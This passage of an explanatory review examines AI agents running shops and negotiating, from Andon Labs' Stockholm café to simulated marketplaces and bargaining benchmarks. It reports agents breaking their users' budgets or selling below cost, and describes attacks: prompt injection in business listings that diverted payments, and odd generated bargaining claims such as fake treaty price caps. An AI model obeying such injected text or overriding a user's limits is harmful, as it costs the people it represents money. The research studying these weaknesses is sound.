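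The shop may be worth the money to Andon Labs anyway. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it except marketing. Andon Labs says the shop isn't a commercial venture and is meant to record what agents do with real money. But Luna was instructed to make a profit and hasn't done so.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put an agent called Mona, which first ran on Google's Gemini, in charge. Human baristas make the coffee and get their instructions over Slack. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Andon Labs told Mona to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself.

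Mona handled the paperwork well. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Its food orders were much worse. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post by Andon Labs that describes how Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame."

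Mona also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought this happened because Mona forgot old orders once they dropped out of its limited context window. That could explain buying something twice, but not buying the eggs, because to avoid that mistake Mona needed to know about the kitchen, not about past orders. An agent could make either mistake without having conflicting goals.

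Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 to compare how the two models managed the café. A barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, told a reporter for Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) that the new Mona monitored the café much more closely, checking stock down to the box and asking why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. The café had no cinnamon buns on the day of the reporter's visit because Mona hadn't ordered any.

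The same report describes a booking for 150 people that Mona did not tell the staff about, and a delivery it scheduled for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no way to get in. It isn't clear which model was running in either case. The missing buns suggest that a more careful model can still lose track of basic tasks, although one visit is weak evidence.

When asked through Grzelczak whether it wanted to make a lot of money, Mona replied that the café needed profit to survive but that it didn't want to be greedy. This fits its instructions to be friendly and make a profit. Mona could describe a consistent goal, but it often failed to do the ordinary work the goal required.

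By May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, according to an Associated Press story in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. When Nextgov/FCW's reporter visited in June, a screen in the café showed 18,486 kronor left from a higher starting figure of 300,000 kronor (about $28,000). The café had lost another 715 kronor that morning. At 715 kronor a day, the rest would have lasted less than four weeks.

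The café was still open in November, so it had probably reduced its losses or received more money. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

None of these accounts describes a customer talking Mona into a large giveaway. Its newer models may be harder to fool than the one in the Journal's first trial, but far fewer people were trying to fool them, since nearly 70 journalists set out to beat Claudius for fun and most café customers presumably came only for coffee. The baristas also stand between Mona and the customers, and would notice if it agreed to something absurd.

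### Losses without customers

At the end of November 2026, Andon Labs had three newer models each launch five online businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money. The totals and averages below come from the results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

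| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, partly because it spent only $65 per business on advertising. Claude Fable 5.2 found almost all the customers but lost more than twice as much money. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which model is the better seller. There were only 12 sales in total, so customers had hardly any chance to exploit the agents. They could have taken advantage of the easy refunds, but the businesses ran for only 77 hours, which was too short to learn whether anyone would.

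## Controlled experiments in simulated marketplaces

In a simulated market, the experimenter decides what everything is worth to each side, so every deal has known reservation prices. The experimenter can also rerun a deal thousands of times with one detail changed. By contrast, nobody can say exactly what the Happy Hour store credit cost Andon Labs, because that depends on what the goods cost and who else would have bought them.

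### A market of 400 agents

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a market that Microsoft built for such experiments, in which 100 customer agents buy from 300 business agents. The businesses are Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. Each customer wants one to three dishes or services and one or two extras, such as live music. A purchase goes like this:

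1. The customer's agent searches the market and gets a list of business names and descriptions.
2. It sends messages to some of the businesses to ask about prices and extras.
3. The business agents answer and may send a proposal with items, quantities and prices.
4. The customer's agent pays for one of the proposals.

The customer's gain from the purchase, or utility, is

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*.

Here *V* is the value to the customer of getting everything they asked for, which the experimenters set at twice the average price of the items. *F*, for fit, is 1 if the purchase includes every item and extra, and 0 otherwise. *P* is the price.

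One sample customer, Alice Babel, wants a plate of crispy flautas (rolled, fried tortillas) at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. If the dish costs $11 on average, *V* is $22.

| Restaurant | Price | Extras | Alice's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $12 | Outdoor seating and live music | $22 − $12 = $10 gain |
| B | $9 | Live music only | $0 − $9 = $9 loss |

Restaurant B's meal is cheaper but a worse deal, and an agent that forgot to ask about the seating would buy it. The experimenters told the agents to meet every requirement at the lowest price, so restaurant B is clearly the wrong choice under those instructions. The formula does exaggerate Alice's loss, since a real customer would probably still enjoy the flautas indoors.

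When the market gave the stronger models the three best-matching businesses at the start, several came close to the highest total gain possible. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and by only 4% with GPT-4o. Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace*, a blog post about the same experiments, explains that Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. These customers lost out even though no business had tried to cheat them.

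### Lies in the business descriptions

Bansal and colleagues then added manipulative text to some of the descriptions. Some businesses claimed awards and certificates they didn't have, some made up large numbers of satisfied customers, and some warned that rivals' food was unsafe. Others used prompt injection. The basic version instructed agents to choose the business, and the stronger version also included made-up emergencies at its competitors.

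| Model of the customer's agent | False credentials, invented popularity, fear | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The strong version diverted many payments in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the manipulators | Often diverted every payment |
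| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Many more payments, especially after false credentials and invented popularity | Often diverted every payment |

Another model, Qwen3-14B, also paid the manipulators very little, but only because it rarely managed to pay anyone. Low payments to manipulators therefore do not by themselves show that an agent resists manipulation.

The results are counts of payments, and a diverted payment costs the customer money only if another business had a better offer. If two restaurants both suit Alice at the same price, an agent can choose between them based on a fake award, and she loses nothing under the formula.

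An agent that pays more because a restaurant falsely claims an award is giving weight to something its principal didn't ask for, as the Happy Hour agent did with its trust scores. The agent can't check whether the restaurant won the award, but a false belief alone wouldn't explain the higher payment. Awards don't appear in the formula or in the agent's instructions, so an agent that believed the claim and still wanted the lowest suitable price would ignore it.

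The warnings about unsafe food differ because an agent that believed them would have a good reason to avoid the rivals. No customer wants food poisoning, even if the formula doesn't account for it. Prompt injection gives the agent a false belief about who is in charge. Replays in which the agent knows the claim is false would help separate these cases.

### Taking the first offer

Almost every model had a strong tendency to accept whichever proposal arrived first. Microsoft Research gives these shares for five of them:

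| Model | Took the first offer | Took the second | Took the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

The lowest share that Bansal and colleagues mention is 60%, for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market. All these percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, so each may come from as few as 15 purchases. Even 15 would be enough to rule out chance for the five models in the table, since an agent picking at random among three offers would have less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of taking the first at least 12 times. GPT-4.1's 60% is weaker evidence, because random choice would produce nine or more out of 15 about 3% of the time.

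Taking the first offer is expensive when prices vary. Suppose three restaurants meet all of Alice's requirements, and each price is equally likely to be anywhere between $8 and $14. On average, the first offer will cost $11 and the cheapest will cost $9.50. Alice loses nothing by waiting in the simulation, so an agent that takes the first offer wastes an average of $1.50 per meal. That choice would be sensible for a hungry person who would pay $2 to avoid the wait.

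An agent like this will buy from A when A answers first and from B when B answers first. It may be stopping at the first acceptable offer without comparing the two. That is a poor way to search, and it can make the agent appear to reverse its preference even when its preferences are consistent. An experimenter could test this by putting both offers in one message and trying them in both orders. If the agent picks the cheaper offer each time, its preferences are consistent and it searches badly. If its choice still depends on the order, the problem is in how it compares offers.

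Another result from the same market supports the idea that the agents were searching badly. When the search returned three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position in the list about equally often. They showed a strong preference only when offers arrived one after another. Qwen3-4B did worse on the list test, choosing the last business 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

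A seller doesn't need to lie to exploit an agent that takes the first offer. Suppose a restaurant answers instantly and asks Alice for $20. She values the meal at $22, so she appears to gain $2. But if another restaurant was about to offer the same meal for $10, she would have gained $12 by refusing, so her reservation price was really $10. She pays $10 more because the first restaurant replied sooner, and it can do this again tomorrow because the agent consistently takes the first offer.

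The problem is easy to fix without altering the model. To protect Alice, the platform could collect offers for a minute and deliver them together, or the agent's scaffold could block payment until three offers had arrived.

### The coffee-bean game

The Magentic experimenters wrote their manipulative descriptions by hand, but Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, used a language model to generate bargaining strategies. The model read 2,500 Wikipedia articles on subjects from game theory to ancient trade routes and turned each into about 12 strategies, roughly 30,000 in all. Many were bizarre. One buyer claimed that an international treaty capped the price of coffee beans, another that a climate emergency would soon make them worthless, and another that its payment software couldn't go any higher.

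The researchers tried the strategies in a small version of the Microsoft market with one seller and one buyer. The seller has 10 coffee beans, worth $4 each to it, and the buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. They have five turns to make offers, accept or walk away, and each agent's goal is to maximize the combined value of its cash and beans. Any price between $4 and $8 leaves both better off, and a seller that accepts less than $4 makes a loss.

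Suppose the buyer says that a treaty limits the price to $2, and the seller gives in and sells everything.

| Deal | Value the seller ends with | Value the buyer ends with |
|---|---|---|
| No sale | $40 in beans | $30 in cash |
| 5 beans at $6 | $30 in cash + $20 in beans = $50 | $40 in beans |
| 10 beans at $2 | $20 in cash | $10 in cash + $80 in beans = $90 |

The seller would lose $20 compared with walking away.

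Even a seller that believed the false claim about the treaty would have no reason to make this sale. If the law did cap the price at $2, the seller would do better to keep the beans, which it values at $4 each. Likewise, a seller that believes the buyer's payment software can't pay more than $2 should refuse to sell. Only the emergency gives a seller a reason to sell cheaply, because beans that will soon be worthless are worth selling at almost any price. An analysis of the losing games could therefore sort them by the kind of claim. If most of the losses followed claims about price limits, the sellers were reasoning badly or going along with the buyer, whether or not they believed the claims.

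The seller may also have accepted a loss because it wanted the best result for both parties. As the last column shows, the two sides together have $70 of value with no sale, $90 after the sale at $6 and $110 after the sale at $2. The buyer values the beans more than the seller does, but it can afford at most seven at $4 or more, so it can get all 10 only if the seller charges less than $4 and takes a loss. Giving the buyer $80 would remove this reason to sell at a loss, since the buyer could then afford all 10 beans at any price up to $8. If the losing sales continued, concern for the buyer's side would be a less likely explanation.

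### How often the odd claims worked

In 1,000 plain games between two copies of GPT-5.1, which the charts label GPT-5, neither side made a loss. With the generated strategies, the seller made a loss in 0.5% of games when it ran on GPT-5.1, 0.2% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.1% on Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. In some games the Qwen seller lost nearly everything it had.

The strategies probably caused GPT-5.1's losses, because a seller with a true loss rate of 0.5% would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 1,000 games without a loss. Huang and colleagues don't report plain games for the other two models, so some of Qwen3-4B's losses may be ordinary mistakes that it would also make against an honest buyer. The gap between GPT-5.1 and Gemini is also hard to interpret without knowing how many games each played. If each played 1,000, the difference would be five losses versus two.

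An average over thousands of strategies can hide a few that work very well. A 0.5% loss rate could mean that every strategy works once in 200 games, or that one strategy in 100 works half the time and the rest never do. The second is worse for a shop, because a buyer who found a good strategy could reuse it. Even if each strategy works only once in 200 games, a buyer who can keep trying will eventually get a bad deal accepted. Huang and colleagues write that the strategies "consistently compromised even frontier models," which is an odd description of a 0.5% average unless some strategies worked far more often than others.

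### Claims that training doesn't cover

Huang and colleagues think the odd claims worked because safety training doesn't cover them. Models learn from human writing, which is full of the tricks that work on people. Human raters then judge the models' answers, and human testers try the attacks they can think of. These stages prepare a model for manipulation that might fool a person, but they rarely include claims so strange that no person would fall for them. The model has no practised response to such a claim, so it follows its training to be helpful and goes along with the story.

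The sellers' handling of familiar tactics supports this idea. They held their price against extreme opening offers and appeals to authority, and sometimes identified the tactic in their reasoning. The conversations with generated strategies were also much more varied than the plain ones. But the researchers don't report a loss rate for the familiar tactics or whether the strangest strategies worked best. If the idea is right, stranger claims should succeed more often than familiar ones that ask for the same price. Training a model on half of the strategies and testing it on the other half would show whether it learns to resist strange claims in general or only the ones it has seen.

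The post compares the strategies to tricks that Wall Street Journal staff played on Claudius. The comparison works well for the Soviet vending machine trick but less well for the forged board papers, since forgeries fool people too.

An operator can't write a rule in advance for every strange claim, but in the coffee game a price floor of $4 would prevent every sale at a loss without such rules.

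### The follow-up with newer models

Huang and colleagues announced a forthcoming benchmark, SRbench, and said it had shown a similar weakness in newer models, including GPT-5.4. Microsoft Research released it five days later, on 11 May, as *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026). It tests GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on two tasks, buying a product and arranging a meeting. The agent on the other side always runs on Gemini 3 Flash.

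In the buying task, each side has a private reservation price. The benchmark scores the buyer by the share of the possible gain it captures:

score = (buyer's reservation price − price paid) / (buyer's reservation price − seller's reservation price).

If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, the buyer's agent scores 0.5 for a price of $80 and 0.05 for $98. All four models scored close to zero on average, even against sellers that weren't trying to manipulate them. They nearly always closed a deal, almost always at about the highest price their principal would pay.

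Paying $98 is poor bargaining, but it isn't exploitation unless the user could have bought the product elsewhere for less. The score doesn't measure how often buyers exceeded their limit, because it gives a price of $110 the same zero as a price of $100. The seller always opened above the buyer's limit, so an agent that accepted the first offer, as so many did in the larger market, would overpay every time.

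Microsoft Research also compared each agent's steps with those of a simple, careful negotiator, which gathers information first and concedes slowly. GPT-4.1 did badly on both the steps and the result in 95% of purchases. The three newer models took mostly sensible steps but still got a poor price about 90% of the time. They had apparently learned to push back but not how to get a better deal. Telling the agents to get the best possible outcome for the user helped a little. GPT-5.4 improved most, by 0.12, or $4.80 in the example with a $40 range.

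Hostile sellers, some using the whimsical strategies, had little effect on results in the buying task. The agents refused to deal with them more often than they refused hostile meeting requests, and when they did buy, they captured about as little value as before. Scores were already near zero, so they could hardly fall further. There is therefore still no direct comparison for the coffee-bean losses on newer models.

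The meeting-scheduling tests provide better evidence of manipulation. The agent received a list showing how much its user liked each free time slot, and the other side's preferences were the exact opposite. Hostile requests led GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash to accept much worse times, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused such requests more often. Since the agent had the list, missing information about the user's preferences can't explain these results. The agent may have treated a false story about the meeting as true, or the pressure may have changed how much weight it gave to those preferences.

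Later in the year, some of the same researchers tried to change the model itself. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that the habits that make an assistant pleasant can make it a poor representative, because it reveals private information and gives in at the first resistance. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on six kinds of negotiation, including marketplace deals and meetings. Such training could make an agent bargain harder without a price floor, but its deals could still be inconsistent with one another.

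### Position on the page

A shopping agent can also make bad choices when nobody talks to it. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shopping site that shows eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products, changed their prices and ratings slightly, and gave some of them random labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick," so a product's position and labels had nothing to do with its quality.

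All three models in the main experiment preferred the top row. The researchers estimated how much each feature added to a product's chance of selection, which makes it possible to express the preference as a price. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row added 1.224 to a product's score, and a higher price subtracted 1.623 times the logarithm of the increase. The two cancel out when the price rises by a factor of

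exp(1.224 / 1.623) ≈ 2.1.

With GPT-4.1, a product in the top row could therefore cost about 1.9 times as much as the same product in the bottom row and sell equally well. The factor was 1.17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Dependence on the page layout explains this preference better than a belief about quality does. Real shopping sites tend to put popular products at the top, so the agent might have mistaken a high position on a random page for a sign of quality. But different models preferred different columns. GPT-4.1 preferred the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle, and Gemini the two on the right. An instruction to ignore position barely helped, and the bias remained when the agents received a plain text list with no pictures. This dependence on layout is a form of incoherence, because the same products at the same prices led to different choices.

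The agents' preference for products labeled "Overall Pick" is easier to defend. The label raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, to 20% with GPT-4.1 and to 43% with Gemini. A shopper who trusts the site has good reason to follow its recommendation, so the agents were wrong mainly because the experimenters had assigned the labels at random. The "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chances, which also makes sense if the agents treated it as advertising.

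In one test, the products were identical except that one was cheaper. When the price difference was small, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest product about 9% of the time. When one product had a rating 0.1 higher than the others, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in about 29% of trials. Larger differences led to fewer errors, so the agents probably overlooked small differences rather than preferring worse products.

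### Wording and praise

Allouah and colleagues also let sellers respond. A second AI agent, told not to invent features, rewrote one product's description to attract the shopping agent. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one for an iPhone cover added almost 24 points with Gemini. Part of the gain may have come from useful facts that the old description left out. Measuring the effect of wording alone would require both versions to contain the same facts.

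*Advertising to Agents* (2026) comes closer to that test, with agents that choose between software tools instead of household goods. Adding praise to a listing raised GPT-5.4-mini's rate of choosing it by about 43 percentage points. Checkable claims had no more influence than empty ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also favoured listings full of sales language, but less strongly, and no single type of praise shifted its choices. Since such praise gives the agent almost no information, the shift is good evidence that wording affects choices. The agents may still have treated praise as a sign of quality, which would be a poor way of forming beliefs.

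The newer models still favour certain positions. When two tools had equivalent neutral listings, GPT-5.4-mini chose the first about 86% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second about 80% of the time. A later poster of the Allouah study, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, adds Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and again finds that the effect of position varies by model. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports other shopping experiments in which agents' decisions also shifted predictably and substantially.

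A preference between two equivalent tools costs nothing, so it matters more how much extra an agent will pay for it. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) puts the effect of position at no more than 3.2% of the price for models that took prices into account, 14% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for two models that largely ignored prices. For most models, this is far below the doubling on the imitation shopping site, perhaps because the choices were simpler. The bias became almost total when the agents had to choose from images.

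The same paper warns that such measurements can hide an agent's preference for a position. If an agent always picks the first of two products and the experimenter swaps them half the time, it chooses each product half the time. The agent then seems to have no preference, but its choice is completely predictable, and a seller who could buy the first position would make every sale.

### One deal at a time

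The coffee game ends after one negotiation. Bansal and colleagues kept their market static, so neither side learned from earlier purchases, and SRbench treats each meeting or sale separately. An agent in these tests gets its goal at the start and has to keep track of it for only a few turns. Claudius, by contrast, abolished its discount codes and brought them back days later.

Separate games can reveal some inconsistencies. For example, two fresh conversations are enough to show that an agent's choice between two products changes when they swap sides on the page. But separate games can't show whether an agent's preferences drift over a long history, or whether it would notice that a new deal undoes an old one. Every sale below the reservation price also counts as a loss in these games, although a shop with returning customers might sensibly accept a small loss today to win more business next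 month.

A second round would make the coffee game a better test. Suppose a buyer talks the seller into selling all 10 beans for $3 each, and another trader then offers the beans back at $5 each. If the seller spends its $30 on six beans, it ends up with four fewer beans than it started with and no cash, and no single value for a bean would justify both trades. The seller might have believed a false story during the first sale, so the experimenter should also tell it the truth before the second offer and see whether it can explain why the price of a bean has changed.

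## Bargaining between stronger and weaker agents

Suppose a seller would accept $40 or more for a used lamp, and a buyer would pay up to $60. A sale creates a surplus of $20, and the price determines how the two sides divide it.

| Price | Seller's gain over walking away | Buyer's gain over walking away |
|---|---|---|
| $38 | −$2 | $22 |
| $42 | $2 | $18 |
| $58 | $18 | $2 |
| $65 | $25 | −$5 |

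At $42 or $58, one side has bargained badly but is still $2 better off than with no sale.

Researchers have had language models bargain with each other for several years. In 2024, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues built NegotiationArena, a set of games about sharing, trading and haggling over a price. By early 2026, the best agents did as well as MBA students on business-school cases, according to *PieArena* (2026).

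The share of negotiations that end in a deal is a poor measure of skill, because a seller that accepts every offer closes every sale. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured the surplus an agent won separately from the limits it broke. Each of 13 models negotiated 1,800 times against a programmed counterparty. In some negotiations the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so the right result was no deal. The strongest models closed nearly every possible deal, but they differed in how much surplus they won and how well they kept to the rules.

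### Why a bad bargain can be coherent

A seller that takes $42 for the lamp prefers $42 to keeping it, which is consistent with wanting a profit. If it makes the same poor bargain 100 times, it gains $200, whereas a money pump would leave it poorer. Selling one lamp for $42 and another for $58 isn't inconsistent either, because the buyers may have differed. The seller's choices would conflict if it had both offers at the same time and took the $42.

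Even a perfectly rational agent can end up with very little. In a bargaining model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay makes a deal worth less to them. Let *s* and *b* be the fractions of a deal's value that the seller and the buyer keep when it comes one round later. If the seller makes the first offer, its share of the surplus is

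(1 − *b*) / (1 − *b* × *s*).

With a patient seller (*s* = 0.9) and an impatient buyer (*b* = 0.4), the seller gets about 94% of the surplus. It asks $58.75 for the lamp, which leaves the buyer a gain of $1.25. The buyer could refuse and gain $3.125 in the next round, but it values a gain one round later at only 40% of the amount, which is also $1.25. It gains nothing by waiting, so it accepts.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) told pairs of agents how patient each side was supposed to be. The conditions they varied affected how the agents split the surplus, and patience explained 90% of the resulting differences. A seller may therefore get a poor share because of the patience number in its instructions.

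### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic set up a market in which Claude agents traded its employees' real belongings. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 people in the San Francisco office took part, each with $100 to spend. The trade went through these stages:

1. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave.
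2. Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt for that person's agent.
3. The agents posted items on Slack, made offers and closed deals without consulting anyone.
4. The employees met and exchanged the goods.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The participants didn't know about this difference, or which copy would count, until they completed a survey.

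The copy that counted used only Opus agents, which made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total from more than 500 listed items. Each deal involved two people, so the average person took part in about 5.4 deals.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for the same item across the four markets and found that an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, while an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were about 13% and 12% of the average price, $20.05. Together, they mean an item would sell for about $5.13 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus.

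These estimates may be slightly too high. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own trading partners, and Opus may have been better at finding partners who were eager to trade. Haiku's users may have lost more from missed deals than from worse prices, since a person who misses a good trade loses all of the gain from it.

A broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. If the owner would have accepted $30, both sales were gains. For a lab-grown ruby, Opus asked $60 and several interested agents bid the price up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and settled for $35. If one of those bidders would also have paid more than $35 in Haiku's market, the owner would have done better to refuse and wait. The ruby's reservation price would then be higher than Haiku realised, and the sale would be a loss. Even so, it wouldn't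 show that Haiku's choices conflicted, because Haiku may not have known about the other bidders.

### Whether people noticed

Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. They also ranked the four sets of trades made for them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked Opus's trades higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher.

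The fairness scores support Anthropic's conclusion that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The rankings are weaker evidence, because with only 28 people, 20 would have had to favor Opus for the result to be statistically significant. People were also ranking whole bundles of goods, and someone who got a book they wanted may not care that they paid $2 too much for it.

The disadvantage would be even harder to notice outside an experiment. These participants saw the results of all four markets, but someone whose bike sells for $38 normally never learns that another agent would have got $65.

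Some bad purchases did not result from bargaining. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had apparently judged his taste well but lacked information about what he had.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each offered a book and talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. They also ranked ten books, and their agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their users, and that they traded well with what they knew. An agent in that position can pursue a consistent goal and still get a book its user doesn't want.

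### Instructions to bargain hard

Some Project Deal participants told their agents to open with very low offers, and others asked them to be nice to colleagues. Items from sellers who asked for hard bargaining sold for about $6 more. But those sellers also set asking prices about $26 higher on average, and once Anthropic accounted for this, the remaining effect could have been chance. Their items were not clearly more likely to sell, and buyers who asked for hard bargaining didn't pay less.

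The agents did follow instructions about style. One negotiated throughout as a weary cowboy, at its user's request. So a tough manner probably didn't move prices much in this friendly market. The comparison is imperfect because people chose their own instructions, and those who wanted a tough agent may have differed in other ways. Project Swap avoided this problem by rerunning its markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected the results more than the instructions did.

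Instructions mattered more in other studies than in Project Deal. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues held a competition in which people wrote prompts for agents that then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warmer agents got better results, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. Contestants could refine their prompts, while Project Deal's participants gave a few wishes in a short interview. The patience setting in Liang and Xu's experiment also had a large effect, perhaps because it changed how much a delay mattered to the agent as well as how the agent spoke.

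### Phones, cars and houses

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents negotiate over real consumer products. They collected list prices for 100 electronic devices, vehicles and homes, and had GPT-4o estimate what each cost the seller. Each of nine models then played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, using 50 of the products. Both agents knew the list price, but only the seller knew the cost. The buyer had instructions to get the lowest price and reject anything over its budget, and the seller had to refuse any price below cost.

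Each product came with five buyer budgets. For a Toyota Camry with a list price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596, the highest budget was 20% above the list price, or $32,394. The lowest was 20% below cost, or about $17,277. With that budget, any deal must put the buyer over budget, the seller below cost, or both.

The stronger agents got better prices. When DeepSeek-R1 played both roles, the price fell 6.11% below list on average. When GPT-3.5 was the seller instead, it fell 17.35%. On the Camry, a 6.11% discount would leave the seller about $3,750 in profit, and a 17.35% discount would leave about $715. The weaker seller would make about four fifths less profit than the stronger one, but still more than with no sale. Weaker buyers lost less, paying the same seller 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did.

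A stronger model doesn't always win more when the two sides use different companies' models. In Liang and Xu's tests, replacing GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the buyer did cut the buyer's share of the surplus, from 37.9% to 35.2%. But Qwen3-Max, the strongest Alibaba model they tested, was good at reaching efficient deals and still kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller against the other companies' best models. For the lamp, that share would mean a price of $45.40.

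Some of the buyer agents in Zhu and colleagues' study lost money without exceeding their budgets. When the budget was above the list price, several weaker models sometimes paid more than the list price, often after telling the seller their budget when asked. If the user could have bought the same phone at list price elsewhere, the seller exploited the agent.

Buyers with larger budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford. Average discounts were almost 9 percentage points smaller at the top of the budget range than at the bottom. Part of this gap may arise because a buyer whose budget is 20% below the list price can't buy within budget without a discount of at least 20%. A fairer test would compare budgets at and above the list price, since neither forces a discount. The agent's instructions are to get the lowest price whatever the budget, so if it bargains less only because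 its user has more money, it is letting an irrelevant number affect its choice.

### When an agent breaks its own budget

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes one of these negotiations, in which a user wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally costs about $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900.

Zhu and colleagues counted how often each model exceeded its budget as a buyer or sold below cost as a seller, as a share of all its negotiations:

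| Model | Over budget | Below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

No buyer exceeded a budget at or above the list price. If all five budgets were equally common, Qwen2.5-7B therefore exceeded the three budgets below the list price about 20% of the time. o3 negotiated best overall but went over budget more often than GPT-4o-mini. The smallest differences may not mean much, because GPT-4o judged from the conversations whether the agents had agreed and at what price, and it may have misread a few.

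Breaking a budget is better evidence of incoherence than paying $58 for the lamp, because the agent acts against a limit its user set. A limit the agent only states to the seller doesn't count, since a buyer that says "I can't go above $50" and then pays $55 may have been bluffing.

The iPhone purchase could have several causes. The agent may have wrongly believed its user could afford $900, or it may have cared more about getting a discount than about the budget. If it would also accept $900 as an opening offer, it is consistently ignoring the budget, which suggests it has a goal other than staying within it. If it accepts $900 only after ten rounds of haggling that gave it no new facts, its preferences have shifted.

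Miscalculation is a more likely cause when a limit is harder to check. Liang and Xu's agents negotiated both a quantity and a total payment for goods that the buyer would resell at $60 each. Suppose a buyer expects to sell about 40 units and agrees to take 80 for $2,800. The price of $35 a unit looks profitable, but the buyer can expect to collect about $2,400 and lose about $400.

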